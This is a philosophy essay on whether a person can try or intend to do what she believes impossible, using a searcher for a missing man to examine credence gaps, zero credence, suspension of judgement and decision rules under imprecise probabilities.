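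This explains why it can be rational to try, but it doesn't clearly explain why it would be rational to *intend* the home run, because the value of the home run doesn't affect the total. If *V*(*H*) were −1,000, the total would still be 7 and the batter should still swing.

Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, describe someone in roughly that position. She tries to push over a brick wall for the exercise, though she is certain it won't fall however hard she pushes. She may strongly want it to stay up, perhaps because its fall would destroy a priceless work of art. She is willing to try only because she is certain she will fail. They conclude that a person can try to do something without believing it possible, wanting to do it or intending to do it.

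Adams and others say that people like this only act as if they were trying. Holguín and Lederman reply with a variation in which she is showing shareholders in a wall-building company that nobody can topple the wall. If she only pretended to try, the demonstration would be a fraud. They also point out that anyone who is trying as hard as she can is trying, and that it makes sense to tell someone to try as hard as she can at something everyone knows she can't do. If the wall did fall, it would be strange for her to say she had only been pretending to try.

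These replies seem right about trying, but they don't show that her goal is to push the wall over. She pushes to get exercise, and the wall's falling isn't even a step towards that. Similarly, the office worker swings to win an argument that he would lose with a long hit. The man with the flat battery differs in that he would presumably be delighted if the car started, but he too turns the key to get something he can have even if it doesn't start.

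### Going through the motions

Ludwig distinguishes trying from going through the motions with the example of an executioner who would stop if he saw himself succeeding. The executioner isn't trying to kill anyone, however much his movements resemble an execution, because he would stop just when someone who was trying would carry on.

The woman at the wall fails this test if she would stop pushing as soon as the bricks began to shift. Yet until then she was pushing with all her strength, and it's hard to deny that she was trying to push the wall over. The test may be better at showing whether someone is committed to an end than whether she is trying to reach it.

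Passing the executioner test doesn't prove that she is acting for the sake of the end, though. Holguín and Lederman imagine someone playing chess against a much stronger friend, who has a 99 per cent chance of winning. The friend would be devastated to lose, and equally devastated to notice that his opponent wasn't trying her hardest. She doesn't care about winning for its own sake, and the kindest thing she can do is try her hardest and hope to lose. If she saw a winning move, she would presumably have to play it, because he would notice if she didn't, so she passes the test without wanting to win.

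The searcher who thinks the man drowned also passes the test, and for a simpler reason. If she saw him one Saturday, she would run to him. This makes her quite unlike the woman at the wall, although both are certain they will fail.

### People who want to succeed

The cases most relevant to the searcher are therefore those in which someone wants the end itself. Ludwig finds one in "The Ledge", a short story by Lawrence Sargent Hall. A fisherman takes his son and nephew duck hunting off the coast of Maine, on a ledge that the sea covers at high tide. Their skiff drifts away. As the water rises, the fisherman wedges his feet into a crevice and lifts his son onto his shoulders. Ludwig reads him as knowing that they will both drown, and finds it absurd to deny that he is trying to save the boy. Ludwig rejects the suggestions that the fisherman is only going through the motions, has deceived himself,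 or is irrational.

He also rejects the suggestion that the fisherman means only to keep the boy alive for as long as possible, but that suggestion is harder to dismiss. The father can keep the boy alive a little longer, and each extra minute is worth having, so he has a reason to stand there even if rescue is impossible. In the story, he also tells the boy to kick off his boots and swim for the nearby island if he falls. He may say this to comfort the boy, but it makes more sense if he thinks the boy has a tiny chance.

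Anscombe's example is a prisoner who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, and is determined not to. This is a different problem for cognitivists from the searcher's case. They say that evidence can't settle what someone will do when it is up to him, because it depends on what he decides. The prisoner has decided, and he has excellent evidence that his decision won't last. If intending to stay silent involved believing that he would, he would have to believe both that he will talk and that he won't. His intention makes no allowance for talking in the end, so it differs from the one a critic might attribute to him, which is to hold out only for as long as he can. For him to believe that success is impossible, and not just be certain that he will fail, we have to add that he thinks nobody in his position could hold out.

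Irving Thalberg (1962) describes a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer he strongly but wrongly believes has drowned. Thalberg counts two kinds of thing as impossible. The first would break a law of nature that the agent accepts, such as flying by flapping one's hands. The second is something the agent has no technical means of doing, such as curing a disease that medicine can't yet cure. The lifeguard's task seems to be of the second kind, and beliefs in that kind of impossibility are easier to doubt. A lifeguard may work on a swimmer who looks dead because people who look dead occasionally recover, in which case he gives success some chance.

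A critic can therefore redescribe each of these cases so that the agent has a more modest goal or a little hope. The redescriptions aren't always convincing, but the critic needs only one for each case. To resist them, Ludwig needs an agent who wants the end itself, gives it no chance, and has no lesser end that would explain the effort. The searcher may be such an agent, if devotion to the man keeps her going.

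### What makes it an attempt at that

If an agent can try to do what she believes is impossible, something other than hope of success must connect her action to what she is trying to do. Adams makes this point in objecting that Ludwig's view would let someone try to cross the Atlantic by typing an abstract. For Adams, an activity counts as trying to do something if the agent intends to do that thing, the intention causes the activity in the right way, and the agent doesn't believe that the activity has no chance of working.

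Ludwig shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the office worker intends to hit the ball 50 metres but merely holds the bat out over the plate, as if to bunt. He may not believe that this can't work, and may even think it has a very slight chance, but he still isn't trying to hit the ball 50 metres.

Ludwig replaces Adams's third condition with a means belief. The agent must conceive of what she is doing as designed to bring about the end, and an activity has this status because of the kind of activity it is. Ludwig compares activities with tools. A wrench with a flaw that makes it useless is still a wrench, because a small repair would let it do a wrench's job. A steel ball made by mistake on the same production line isn't a wrench, even a defective one. Similarly, turning the key is the kind of thing that starts cars, so it is still an attempt to start this one even if the driver thinks the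 battery is flat.

For Ludwig, whether an activity counts as trying depends on how much the world, as the agent believes it to be, would have to change for the activity to succeed. If a driver believes that his car has a flat battery, the change is small, and turning the key can still be an attempt to start it. If he believes that the car has no engine, perhaps nothing he does with the key counts as trying to start it. Ludwig applies this to Adams's example of ending world hunger. Sending 30 dollars to UNICEF can be an attempt to end it, even for someone who is sure that hunger will continue, but making coffee in one's kitchen can't.

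Ludwig adds a "least resistance principle". Other things being equal, someone trying to reach an end takes the means she believes to be most effective. A lecturer who has 30 minutes to reach the campus and sets off on foot when he could drive isn't trying to be on time. The principle also applies when every option is hopeless. The agent must then choose the one that would need the smallest change to work.

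This gives a fairly clear account of the searcher. She believes the man drowned. But if he had struggled ashore and lost his memory, she might well find him by showing his photograph to strangers, and she wouldn't by watering her plants. So she can conceive of showing the photograph as a way of finding him. Suppose, though, that she thinks a man who had struggled ashore would be in one of the hospitals on the coast, and she still spends every Saturday walking the same streets. Then, by Ludwig's principle, she probably isn't trying to find him.

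Holguín and Lederman offer counterexamples to Ludwig's principle. An excellent tennis player can try to beat a weak one with her non-dominant hand. Someone who knows that a wall would collapse if pushed at its weak end can try to push it over at its strong end, to show that it falls only when pushed at the weak end. Ludwig can probably accept both cases, because his principle allows for people who have a reason to avoid the most effective means.

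Another example from Holguín and Lederman is harder for the view that trying requires a means belief. Trisecting a 60-degree angle with only a straightedge and compass is mathematically impossible in any circumstances, yet a teacher who knows the proof can try it in front of a class. If the means belief is that an action could bring about this very end in some circumstances, the teacher doesn't have it. She might have a looser one, that she is using the kind of method that divides angles, since the same tools will bisect any angle and trisect a right angle. But it is unclear how loose the means belief can be before it stops excluding anything. Holguín and Lederman also say that most people, if asked to lift a rock with their minds, will stare at it, scrunch up their faces and imagine it rising, and that they are then trying to lift it. Someone who thinks these people are only playing along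 will see this as support for requiring a means belief.

### Two targets

Bratman's 1984 video game example challenges both the Simple View and the claim that trying entails intending. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, steering a missile towards a target in each. Hitting either target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both, the machines shut down and he hits neither. He knows all this. Each target is hard to hit, so he goes for both to improve his chances of hitting one. If he has an independent 20 per cent chance at each, his chance of hitting exactly one is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. Suppose he hits the first target through skill, in the way he was trying to.

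The player hit the first target intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it. His attitude to the second target was exactly the same, so he must have intended to hit that too. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, and Bratman thinks it irrational to have intentions that one believes can't all succeed. Since the player's strategy wasn't irrational, Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target, and so hit the first one intentionally without having intended to.

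If that is right, the second step of Ludwig's argument fails. It also follows that trying doesn't entail intending, because the player was trying to hit each target. On Bratman's account, he had only a guiding desire to hit each one.

Ludwig needn't accept this. He already thinks that a rational person can intend a single thing she believes impossible, so he has little reason to object to two intentions that she believes can't both succeed. The game refutes the Simple View only for those who accept Bratman's consistency requirement, which Ludwig's cases put in doubt. If he gives up the requirement, though, he has to find another explanation of what is wrong with the traveller who intends to fly to New York and to San Francisco on the same afternoon. Perhaps the difference is that aiming at two targets helps the player to hit one, while the traveller gains nothing by intending both trips and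 wastes the price of a ticket.

The dispute matters less for goals than for intentions, because both sides can agree that the player is pursuing two goals and knows he can't reach both. But he thinks he could reach either one, so the game alone doesn't show that a person can pursue a single goal she believes impossible.

### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Since both sides rely on what seems natural to say, Buckwalter and colleagues asked people outside the debate. In their first experiment, 540 adults in the United States each read one of five stories, several of them adapted from the philosophers' cases. The characters were a captured military operative facing torture, a lifeguard with a drowning swimmer, a heroin addict resisting his cravings, a physicist working on a proof, and a man whose car is blocking his neighbour's. In one version of each story, the character believes success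 is impossible and says something like "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture". In the other, the character believes it is possible.

Participants rated the statement that the character intends to succeed on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 6.32 when the character believed success possible and 5.25 when the character believed it impossible, which is lower but still well above the midpoint of 4. The average also depended on the story.

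Participants gave similar ratings when asked whether the character had *decided* to succeed, with an average of 5.44 in the impossible version. Holguín and Lederman rely on a contrast between trying and deciding. They find it natural to say that someone is trying to push over a wall she is certain won't fall, but not that she has decided to push it over. But the participants were quite willing to say that someone had decided to do the impossible, at least when he had announced that he would.

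The second experiment, with a final sample of 290, was about Sabrina, the physicist. When she believed the proof impossible, 94 per cent of participants said she intends to solve it if the other option was that she doesn't, but only 46 per cent said so if the other option was that she "is only telling herself she intends" to. When she believed it possible, the figures were 100 and 92 per cent.

Buckwalter and colleagues considered two explanations. People may not think such an intention is possible, and in the first experiment may have been describing things from the character's point of view. Or they may think it is possible but irrational, and have been giving Sabrina the benefit of the doubt. The third experiment, with a final sample of 140, kept the harder choice and added a sentence saying that she cancels all her other work and puts all her time, attention and resources into the proof.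 This time, 82 per cent of those who read the impossible version said that she actually intends to solve it, compared with 96 per cent for the possible version.

This favours the second explanation, but the group sizes may complicate it. The researchers recruited 159 people and excluded 19 who gave the wrong answer about whether Sabrina believed the proof to be possible. That left 80 readers of the possible version and 60 of the impossible one. If the two groups started out about equal, nearly all the excluded people had read the impossible version, so roughly a quarter of its readers said she thought the proof possible. The same arithmetic for the second experiment, which didn't mention her extra effort, gives about 13 per cent. Some readers may have taken her hard work as a sign that she thought she had a chance. If we count the excluded readers, about 62 per cent of those who read the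 impossible version attributed to her both the intention and the belief that she couldn't succeed, which is still a majority but a smaller one.

A related worry is that the others may not have fully accepted the story. Buckwalter and colleagues note that people find it hard to accept a stipulation that something is completely impossible, and that participants may have still thought success was possible. The belief ratings in the first experiment fit this. When the story said outright that the character thought success was impossible, participants rated their agreement that he or she believed this at only 5.45 out of 7 on average.

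Experiments like these can show how people use the word "intend". That matters because Ludwig says that a theory of trying and intending should fit our intuitions about cases, and accuses Adams of redescribing the cases to fit his own theory. If nearly everyone had refused to say that Sabrina intends to solve the proof, Ludwig would have had to explain why. But most people can be wrong about what a concept involves, and their agreeing with a sentence about Sabrina doesn't show that any real person has been in her state of mind. Buckwalter and colleagues say that their results don't show that people can often form such intentions, or that forming them is rational. They also didn't ask whether Sabrina was trying to solve the proof, or whether solving it was her goal.

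### Luck and the first step

Ludwig's argument starts from what people do intentionally, and psychologists have separately studied how people judge whether an action is intentional. Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, reports an example that Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman put to people in 2007. Earl, an excellent bowler, believes that the pins in front of him are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. They are ordinary wooden pins, and he knocks them down easily. Most people said that he did it intentionally. This supports the first step of Ludwig's argument, although Earl is only nearly certain that he'll fail.

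Carlotta Pavese and Paul Henne got the opposite result with a game show. A contestant presses a button that she believes will open one of ten doors at random, and she wins a car if it opens the third. Somebody has rigged the button to always open the third door. People denied that she opened it intentionally, even though she was bound to succeed and thought her chance of success was higher than Earl thought his was. Quillien tentatively suggests that when people imagine how things might have gone, they imagine wooden pins and a fair button, because wooden pins are normal and rigged buttons aren't.

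This explanation comes from Quillien's theory that people call an outcome intentional when the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it. A strong cause is one that would still have led to the outcome if the circumstances had been slightly different. In one of Quillien's studies, 142 people read about Liz, who wants a green gumball and presses a button on a machine. They were more inclined to say that she got a green one intentionally when the machine worked properly and drew from a container of mostly green gumballs (an average rating of 4.65 out of 7) than when it drew by mistake from a container of mostly purple ones (3.14). Liz's state of mind and the colour of the gumball she got were the same in both versions.

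The theory explains why Ludwig has the office worker repeat his hit. A single hit would look like a fluke, and people are reluctant to call flukes intentional. For the same reason, one successful half-court shot by someone who would usually miss is a weaker example than the car, which starts reliably because its battery is fine.

It also weakens the second step of the argument. If people judge that Earl knocked the pins down intentionally because his desire reliably led to their falling, their judgement doesn't show that he intended to knock them down. A desire would be enough, which is close to what Bratman says about the video game. The office worker may not even have the desire, since he wants to prove that he can't hit the ball that far. Quillien's theory then suggests that people would hesitate to say he did it intentionally, though an earlier version also allows for agents who don't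 care whether the outcome happens.

Quillien's evidence is mostly correlational. In one study, judgements about causation accounted for about 64 per cent of the effect of skill on judgements of intentional action, and in the other two they accounted for roughly half of the effect measured, so something else may be involved. But the effect of luck still makes it hard to infer what an agent had in mind from people's use of "intentionally". Suppose the searcher is wrong and the man is alive. People will probably say that she found him intentionally if a stranger recognises the photograph and takes her to him, but probably not if she bumps into him at the dentist's. Her state of mind on all the earlier Saturdays could have been the same in both cases.

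## Giving success no credence and giving it zero credence

Someone who thinks the search makes no sense might argue like this:

1. The searcher gives no credence to finding the man.
2. So her credence that she will find him is zero.
3. So searching has no expected value for her as a way of finding him.
4. So she is irrational, or she isn't really trying to find him.

"Gives no credence" has two meanings. The critic may mean that the searcher has no degree of confidence in finding the man, as a broken thermometer has no reading, or that her degree of confidence is zero, as a working thermometer may read zero. If he means that it is zero, step 2 only repeats step 1, and step 1 is true of the woman who is certain that nobody could find him now. If he means that she has no degree of confidence, step 1 may be true of the woman who has never considered her chances, but step 2 doesn't follow.

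"No expected value" in step 3 is ambiguous in the same way. A credence of zero gives the search an expected value of zero as a way of finding him, whereas having no credence leaves the expected value undefined.

Step 4 is doubtful even when her credence in success is zero, because she may have other reasons to adopt a plan for finding him, as Ludwig argues. When she has no credence in success, step 4 has no support, because it relies on a calculation that nobody can carry out.

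### Hearing "doesn't believe" as "believes not"

The way people talk about belief makes the mistake easy. Schwarz, in *On neg-raising*, gives the example "John doesn't believe that he will win", which listeners normally take to mean that John believes he *won't* win. Taken literally, the sentence would also be true if John had never thought about it. Linguists call this pattern neg-raising because some once proposed that "not" starts out next to "win" and moves up to "believe". Schiller, in *What's your opinion?*, notes that it happens with "think" and "want" but not with "know". If Maya doesn't know that Hiroko is coming, nobody concludes that Maya knows Hiroko isn't coming.

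According to a common explanation, listeners assume that the searcher either believes she will find the man or believes she won't. When they hear that she doesn't believe she will, they conclude that she believes she won't. This reasoning is valid, but the assumption is false if she has never considered the question. There are many questions on which nobody has an opinion. One of Schiller's examples is what Shakespeare ate for lunch on his thirtieth birthday.

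People hear "I don't think he will win" as "I think he won't" even when they know that the speaker has no grounds for an opinion. Schiller imagines three horses with equal chances of winning a race. If someone who knows this says "I don't think Gerald will win", the speaker seems to have learned something bad about Gerald. Schiller suggests that people normally use sentences about what someone believes to answer the question of what that person's opinion is, which presupposes that the person has one. Schwarz reports that there is no consensus on the cause, and that some people think "doesn't believe he will win" entails "believes he won't".

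Neg-raising only partly explains how the critic gets from no credence to zero credence, because someone who believes that she won't find the man may still give herself one chance in ten. The idiom may explain the rest, since a person who says "I give no credence to that rumour" usually means that he rejects it. If the critic means that the searcher has no opinion about whether she'll find the man, it would be clearer to say that.

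### Five states of mind

Suppose that a friend asks five women, all walking the same streets, whether they will find the man they are looking for.

- One has never considered the matter. She has been busy with the posters, and the question takes her by surprise.
- One suspends judgement. She has gone over everything the police told her and hasn't taken a side.
- One has an imprecise credence. She puts her chances somewhere between zero and 5 per cent, and can't narrow the range.
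- One has a credence gap. Neither a number nor a range describes her confidence, because she has no degree of confidence in finding him.
- One has zero credence. She is sure he drowned.

A person can be in more than one of these states at once. A traveller who has never considered whether there is a camel on the platform would still turn down an even bet that there is one. Ramsey and de Finetti measure credence by the bets a person would accept, so by their measure she has a low credence that there is a camel. Failing to consider a question therefore doesn't guarantee a gap in credence. A gap can also remain after a good deal of thought, if the person finds nothing to base a degree of confidence on.

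Suspending judgement is different from having no attitude, as Lord's description implied. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, points out that neither rocks nor people who have no concept of God are agnostics. Archer, in *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, describes agnosticism as a questioning stance, belief as an affirming one, and disbelief as a denying one.

The differences matter when new evidence arrives. Suppose a stranger says he saw the man last week, and that such a report is ten times as likely if the searcher will find him as if she won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, a credence of 0.02 rises to about 0.17. The range from 0 to 0.05 becomes a range from 0 to about 0.34. A credence of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by ten gives zero. The rule doesn't apply to the woman with a gap, who has no starting credence to revise,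 although the report may lead her to form one. A report like this would shake many people who say they are certain that someone is dead. Either their credence in finding him was tiny rather than zero, or they don't revise their credences by the rule.

### Is suspending judgement a credence?

If suspending judgement were the same as having a credence of 0.5, the woman who suspends judgement would be quite hopeful. Jane Friedman argued in 2013 that suspending judgement can't be the same as having any precise credence. To begin with, as del Rio sets out the argument, someone can suspend judgement without having a credence of exactly 0.5. In a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets, a player's credence that her ticket will win should be slightly above 0.5, but she should still suspend judgement about whether it will.

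A wider band around 0.5 has the same problem. Suppose someone has no evidence about ten unrelated claims and gives each a credence of 0.5. She has no evidence about whether all ten are true, so she may suspend judgement about that as well, but her credence in it should be 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. Her credence that at least one is true should be about 0.999. With more claims, these numbers get as close to 0 and 1 as we like. The band would therefore have to include everything between 0 and 1, and only a credence of exactly 1 could count as belief.

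Friedman also argued against the view that suspension is any credence between 0 and 1. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, reconstructs her argument along these lines:

1. If suspending judgement just is having a credence between 0 and 1, nobody can be permitted to suspend judgement about a claim and also be required to give it zero.
2. Without evidence for or against an ordinary claim, a person is permitted to suspend judgement about it.
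3. There are ordinary claims for which a person has no evidence either way and to which she is required to give zero.
4. So suspending judgement isn't just having a credence between 0 and 1.

Friedman supports the third step with the example of a table's exact length. There are uncountably many possible lengths, meaning they can't all be put in a list, even an endless one. The table has only one of them, so a person's credences in them can't add up to more than 1, and she has to give some of them zero credence.

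Del Rio replies that she doesn't have to give zero credence to any particular length. Her evidence allows her to give "exactly 2 metres" a positive credence, as long as she gives less to other lengths. Her evidence also permits her to suspend judgement, and if she must give that length zero credence, it is because of the credences she already has. The argument works only if the permission and the requirement have the same source.

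He also distinguishes two ways of having no evidence. Philo has a ticket but doesn't know what it is for, or even whether it is a lottery ticket. Sophie knows that hers is one of uncountably many tickets in a lottery with a single winner. Neither has any evidence that favours their own ticket, but Sophie has a good reason to give zero credence to winning and Philo doesn't. The woman who has never considered her chances is much more like Philo. To reach zero credence as Sophie does, she would have to know a great deal about her chances.

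Del Rio rejects this argument but agrees with Friedman's conclusion, and extends it to imprecise credences. He thinks belief can't be credence 1, because people are more confident of some of their beliefs than of others. A person can also believe that a particular ticket in a million-ticket raffle will lose while knowing that its chance of losing is 0.999999, and her credence should match that chance.

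To test ranges, del Rio uses an urn containing an unknown number of marbles, each red or blue. A person who knows nothing else may suspend judgement about whether they are all blue. Suppose suspending judgement requires a range that doesn't go below 0.0001. If she treats the colours as independent and gives each marble a credence of 0.5 of being blue, her credence that all are blue is about 0.00012 for 13 marbles, but about 0.00006 for 14, which is too low. With enough marbles, any other lower limit above zero would fail too. Ranges that go down to 0 or up to 1 avoid this problem, but he argues that counting them as suspension rules out comparisons of confidence that people can plainly make. He concludes that no account of suspension in terms of credences alone is satisfactory.

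This is still disputed, but the critic would need a very particular account of suspension to infer "her credence is zero" from "she suspends judgement". Even the accounts that del Rio attacks don't support that inference, and the view that suspension is any credence between 0 and 1 rules it out.

Jackson, in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, argues that belief and credence can diverge quite widely. Staffel's lottery was a case of thinking something likely without believing it, and Jackson adds cases of believing something while thinking it unlikely. Jim, who is jealous by temperament, can't stop believing that his partner is unfaithful, even though he admits that it is improbable. Jackson thinks the case that such states are possible is stronger than the case that they can be rational. If Jim's state is possible, a searcher could likewise be unable to stop believing that she'll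 find the man, while putting her chances at one in a hundred. A friend who knows that she believes this may therefore still not know how likely she thinks it is.

Jackson and del Rio disagree about whether someone can suspend judgement about a claim while giving it zero credence. Del Rio finds it hard to imagine being certain that a table isn't exactly 2 metres long while suspending judgement about whether it is. Jackson adapts a case from Sarah Moss in which someone gives zero credence to a dart hitting the exact centre of a board, but withholds belief because the dart might hit it. They seem to disagree partly because del Rio treats zero credence in a claim as certainty that the claim is false.

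### Probability zero and impossibility

Suppose a dart is sure to hit a board, its tip is a single point, and it is equally likely to land on any of the board's uncountably many points. If each point had a probability of one in a million, a million and one points would together have a probability greater than 1. Any other positive probability leads to the same problem, so each point must have probability zero. But the dart does land on one of them, so an event with probability zero happens. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* describes this as a feature of standard probability theory, in which an event can have probability zero without being impossible.

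Some philosophers prefer to reserve zero credence for the impossible, a principle they call regularity. One way to do this is to use the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, argues that this popular proposal results from two mistakes. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Alan Hájek argues that rationality doesn't require regularity at all. The slides for his talk *Staying Regular?* list two ways to violate regularity: giving a possibility probability zero and giving it no probability. Hájek treats these as distinct, though he says both cause trouble for expected utility theory.

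A credence of zero therefore doesn't prove that the searcher thinks she can't find the man. But a missing man isn't much like a point on a dartboard, and a real person who gives zero credence to finding him probably does so because she thinks he is dead. Replacing the zero with an infinitesimal wouldn't make a costly search worthwhile either, since an infinitesimal multiplied by any ordinary value is less than any ordinary cost.

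The difference could matter if searching were free. With a credence of zero, searching and staying at home would both have an expected value of zero. But if she thought success was still possible, she would have a reason to go, because she might find him and couldn't end up worse off. Sophie would have the same reason to accept a free ticket in her lottery.

### Zero belief on both sides

In ordinary probability theory, a person's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. If her credence in success is zero, her credence in failure must be 1. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in which this isn't so. It starts with one unit of "mass", which represents the weight of a person's evidence, and divides it among sets of possibilities. Mass on a set supports the claim that the truth is somewhere in that set, without favouring any possibility within it. The degree of belief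 in a claim *A* is the total mass on sets that guarantee *A*:

Bel(*A*) = the sum of *m*(*B*) for every set *B* contained in *A*.

The plausibility of *A*, written Pl(*A*), is 1 − Bel(not-*A*), which measures how far the evidence leaves *A* open.

Let *A* be the claim that the searcher finds the man. The table shows three bodies of evidence she might have. In the middle one, a witness says he saw the man drown. She puts 0.6 of the mass on what he says and leaves the rest uncommitted.

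| Evidence | Mass on *A* | Mass on not-*A* | Uncommitted mass | Bel(*A*) | Bel(not-*A*) | Pl(*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None either way | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A doubtful witness | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Proof that he drowned | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bel(*A*) is 0 in every row, but success is ruled out only in the last row. With no evidence, Bel(*A*) and Bel(not-*A*) are both 0 without contradiction, because all the mass is on the set that contains both possibilities.

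This shows that the combination is coherent, but not that anyone is in such a state. Bel measures support, so a Bel of 0 isn't a probability of 0. Course slides from NC State (2022) treat a belief function as a lower limit on probability. On that interpretation, the row with no evidence describes a woman whose credence covers everything from 0 to 1. But a woman who has never considered her chances hasn't concluded that she has no evidence, so she may have no belief function, just as she has no probability.

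### A search worth 100 that costs 1

Suppose finding the man has a value of 100 to the searcher, a day's search has a value of −1, and she has no chance of finding him if she stays at home. If *p* is her credence that a search will find him, the expected value of searching is 100*p* − 1. Staying at home has a value of 0, so the two options are equally good when *p* is 0.01.

With a credence of 0.02, searching has an expected value of +1, and she should go. With a credence of zero, it has an expected value of −1, and she should stay at home if finding him is all she would gain. If her credence is the range from 0 to 0.05, the expected value ranges from −1 to +4. If she has a credence gap, there is no *p* and so no expected value.

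The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise credence to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. Here, the most pessimistic member values the search at −1 and the most optimistic at +4. When the members disagree, the searcher needs a way to decide. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules, including the four in this table. The Γ (gamma) in two of the rules' names stands for the set of probabilities.

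| Rule | How to choose | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Take the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Stay at home, because 0 is better than −1 |
| Γ-maximax | Take the option whose highest expected value is highest | Search, because 4 is better than 0 |
| Maximality | Reject an option only if one particular alternative is better on every probability in the range | Either |
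| E-admissibility | Accept an option only if it is best on at least one probability in the range | Either |

Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when she has more than two options. Suppose she could also search for half a day, at a cost of 0.6 and with half the chance of success. The expected value would be 50*p* − 0.6, which ranges from −0.6 to +1.9. Searching for half a day beats staying at home if *p* is 0.05 and beats a full day's search if *p* is 0, so maximality allows it. But it is never the best of the three options, because staying at home is better when *p* is 0.01 or less and a full day is better when *p* is 0.01 or more. E-admissibility therefore excludes it. A cautious person might still be drawn to half a day as a compromise.

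Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if an alternative is better on every probability in the set. If the searcher's range were 0.02 to 0.05, she should search under every rule in the table, and if it were 0 to 0.005, she should stay at home. With her range of 0 to 0.05, going is a mistake only if Γ-maximin is the right rule. Including zero in her range therefore isn't enough to make the search irrational.

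None of these rules applies to the woman with a gap, because each needs at least one probability. An adviser might suggest that she treat her credence as the range from 0 to 1, which would give an expected value between −1 and +99 and the same results in the table as before. This may be good advice, but if she takes it, she adopts an imprecise credence that she didn't have when she set out.

The searcher could perhaps reason without credences. In *Belief without Credence*, Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2016) discuss a driver who rationally believes that nobody will steal his car in the next five years, but also rationally pays ten dollars to insure it for that time. The usual explanation is that he has a small credence in theft. They argue that we could instead explain it with non-numerical attitudes that are weaker or stronger than belief. Similarly, the searcher might take seriously the possibility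 that the man is still in the city, without believing it or assigning it a probability. That would explain how she could search without a credence, but she would still have some sort of opinion about success, so it doesn't explain how a woman with no opinion could search.

### Do choices reveal a credence?

Bayesians, who represent opinions with probabilities, may deny that the searcher can lack a credence in her success. If we measure credence by choices, as Ramsey and de Finetti did, she can have a credence without ever having considered her chances. She has to go out or stay at home, and her choice reveals how likely she thinks success is. If she gives up 1 unit of value for a chance at something worth 100 units, her credence must be at least 0.01.

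This requires knowing what finding the man is worth to her. If it is worth 10,000, the same choice reveals only a credence of at least 0.0001. One choice isn't enough to distinguish a strong desire from a high credence. Ramsey's method distinguishes them by using many preferences, but Clarke explains that it works only if those preferences satisfy certain assumptions. The method doesn't show that everybody's preferences do.

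A person who prefers neither of two options may be undecided rather than indifferent, though one standard assumption rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a way to tell the difference. Suppose the searcher can't choose between searching on Saturday and visiting her sister. If she is indifferent, a small improvement to one option, such as a free lunch at her sister's, should settle it. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. She will eventually do one or the other, but that won't show that she thought that option at least as good.

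People's choices can also follow a pattern that no precise credence fits. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. If their credence in blue is instead the range from 0 to 2/3, both choices are correct by Γ-maximin, because each time they choose the bet with the higher minimum expected value. Some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than people usually suppose, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that it comes from a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has an advantage. Still, the pattern shows that a person's choices needn't reveal a precise credence.

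A Bayesian could try to measure the searcher's credence more directly by asking her to price a ticket that pays 100 pounds if she finds the man. With a credence of 0.02, she should be willing to buy it for anything under 2 pounds and sell it for anything over that. With the range from 0 to 0.05, she might refuse to pay anything for it, refuse to sell it for less than 5 pounds, and neither buy nor sell at prices in between. If she has a gap, her prices may change with how the question is worded. A steady price would be some evidence of a credence, but she may have formed that credence only because someone asked. She may also refuse to bet on him, which would be better evidence of her feelings for him than of her view of his chances.

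James Joyce objects more generally to reading people's attitudes off their choices, because we can't tell which choices reveal what a person wants without knowing something else about her mind. If the searcher goes out to keep faith with the man, we can infer from what she sacrifices how much keeping faith matters to her, but not how likely she thinks she is to find him.

Even if the Bayesian reply succeeds, it doesn't help the critic. A searcher who gives up 1 unit of value for a chance at something worth 100 reveals a credence of at least 0.01. To maintain that her credence is zero, the critic has to say that she has some reason to search other than the chance of finding the person she is looking for. He then needs evidence of that reason besides the search itself, and her lack of opinion about her chances doesn't provide it.

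## Hope, emotion and devotion in place of belief

People keep at things for years while doubting that they'll manage them. Rioux, in *Hope*, asks how anyone can be serious about such a project, given two claims that both look right:

1. It is rational to believe something only if one's evidence supports it.
2. A decision to do something is serious only if one believes that one will do it.

Suppose a man decides to give up smoking after six failed attempts. His record doesn't support the belief that he'll succeed this time. If a serious decision requires that belief, and believing against the evidence is irrational, then he is either irrational or not serious about quitting. Rioux calls this the puzzle of difficult action. Neither conclusion is attractive, because people build their lives around such decisions, and most of them seem neither irrational nor insincere.

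Berislav Marušić accepts the second claim, which is cognitivism about intention applied to serious decisions, and gives up the first. His answer covers only what is up to the agent, meaning what she won't fail to do as long as she keeps trying. Giving up smoking is up to the smoker because the only likely way for him to fail is to stop trying. He may consult his record when he decides whether to quit and when he works out how. But Marušić thinks that once the smoker has decided, he shouldn't use his record to predict whether he'll follow through. He should believe that he'll quit, and base that belief on his reasons for quitting, such as his children's health.

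Marušić and Schwenkler deny that this amounts to believing something because the belief is useful. Confidence might steady the smoker's nerves, but they don't count that as a reason for him to be confident. They also let evidence overrule the belief when it suggests that the action is impossible for him, since he can't respond to that by trying harder.

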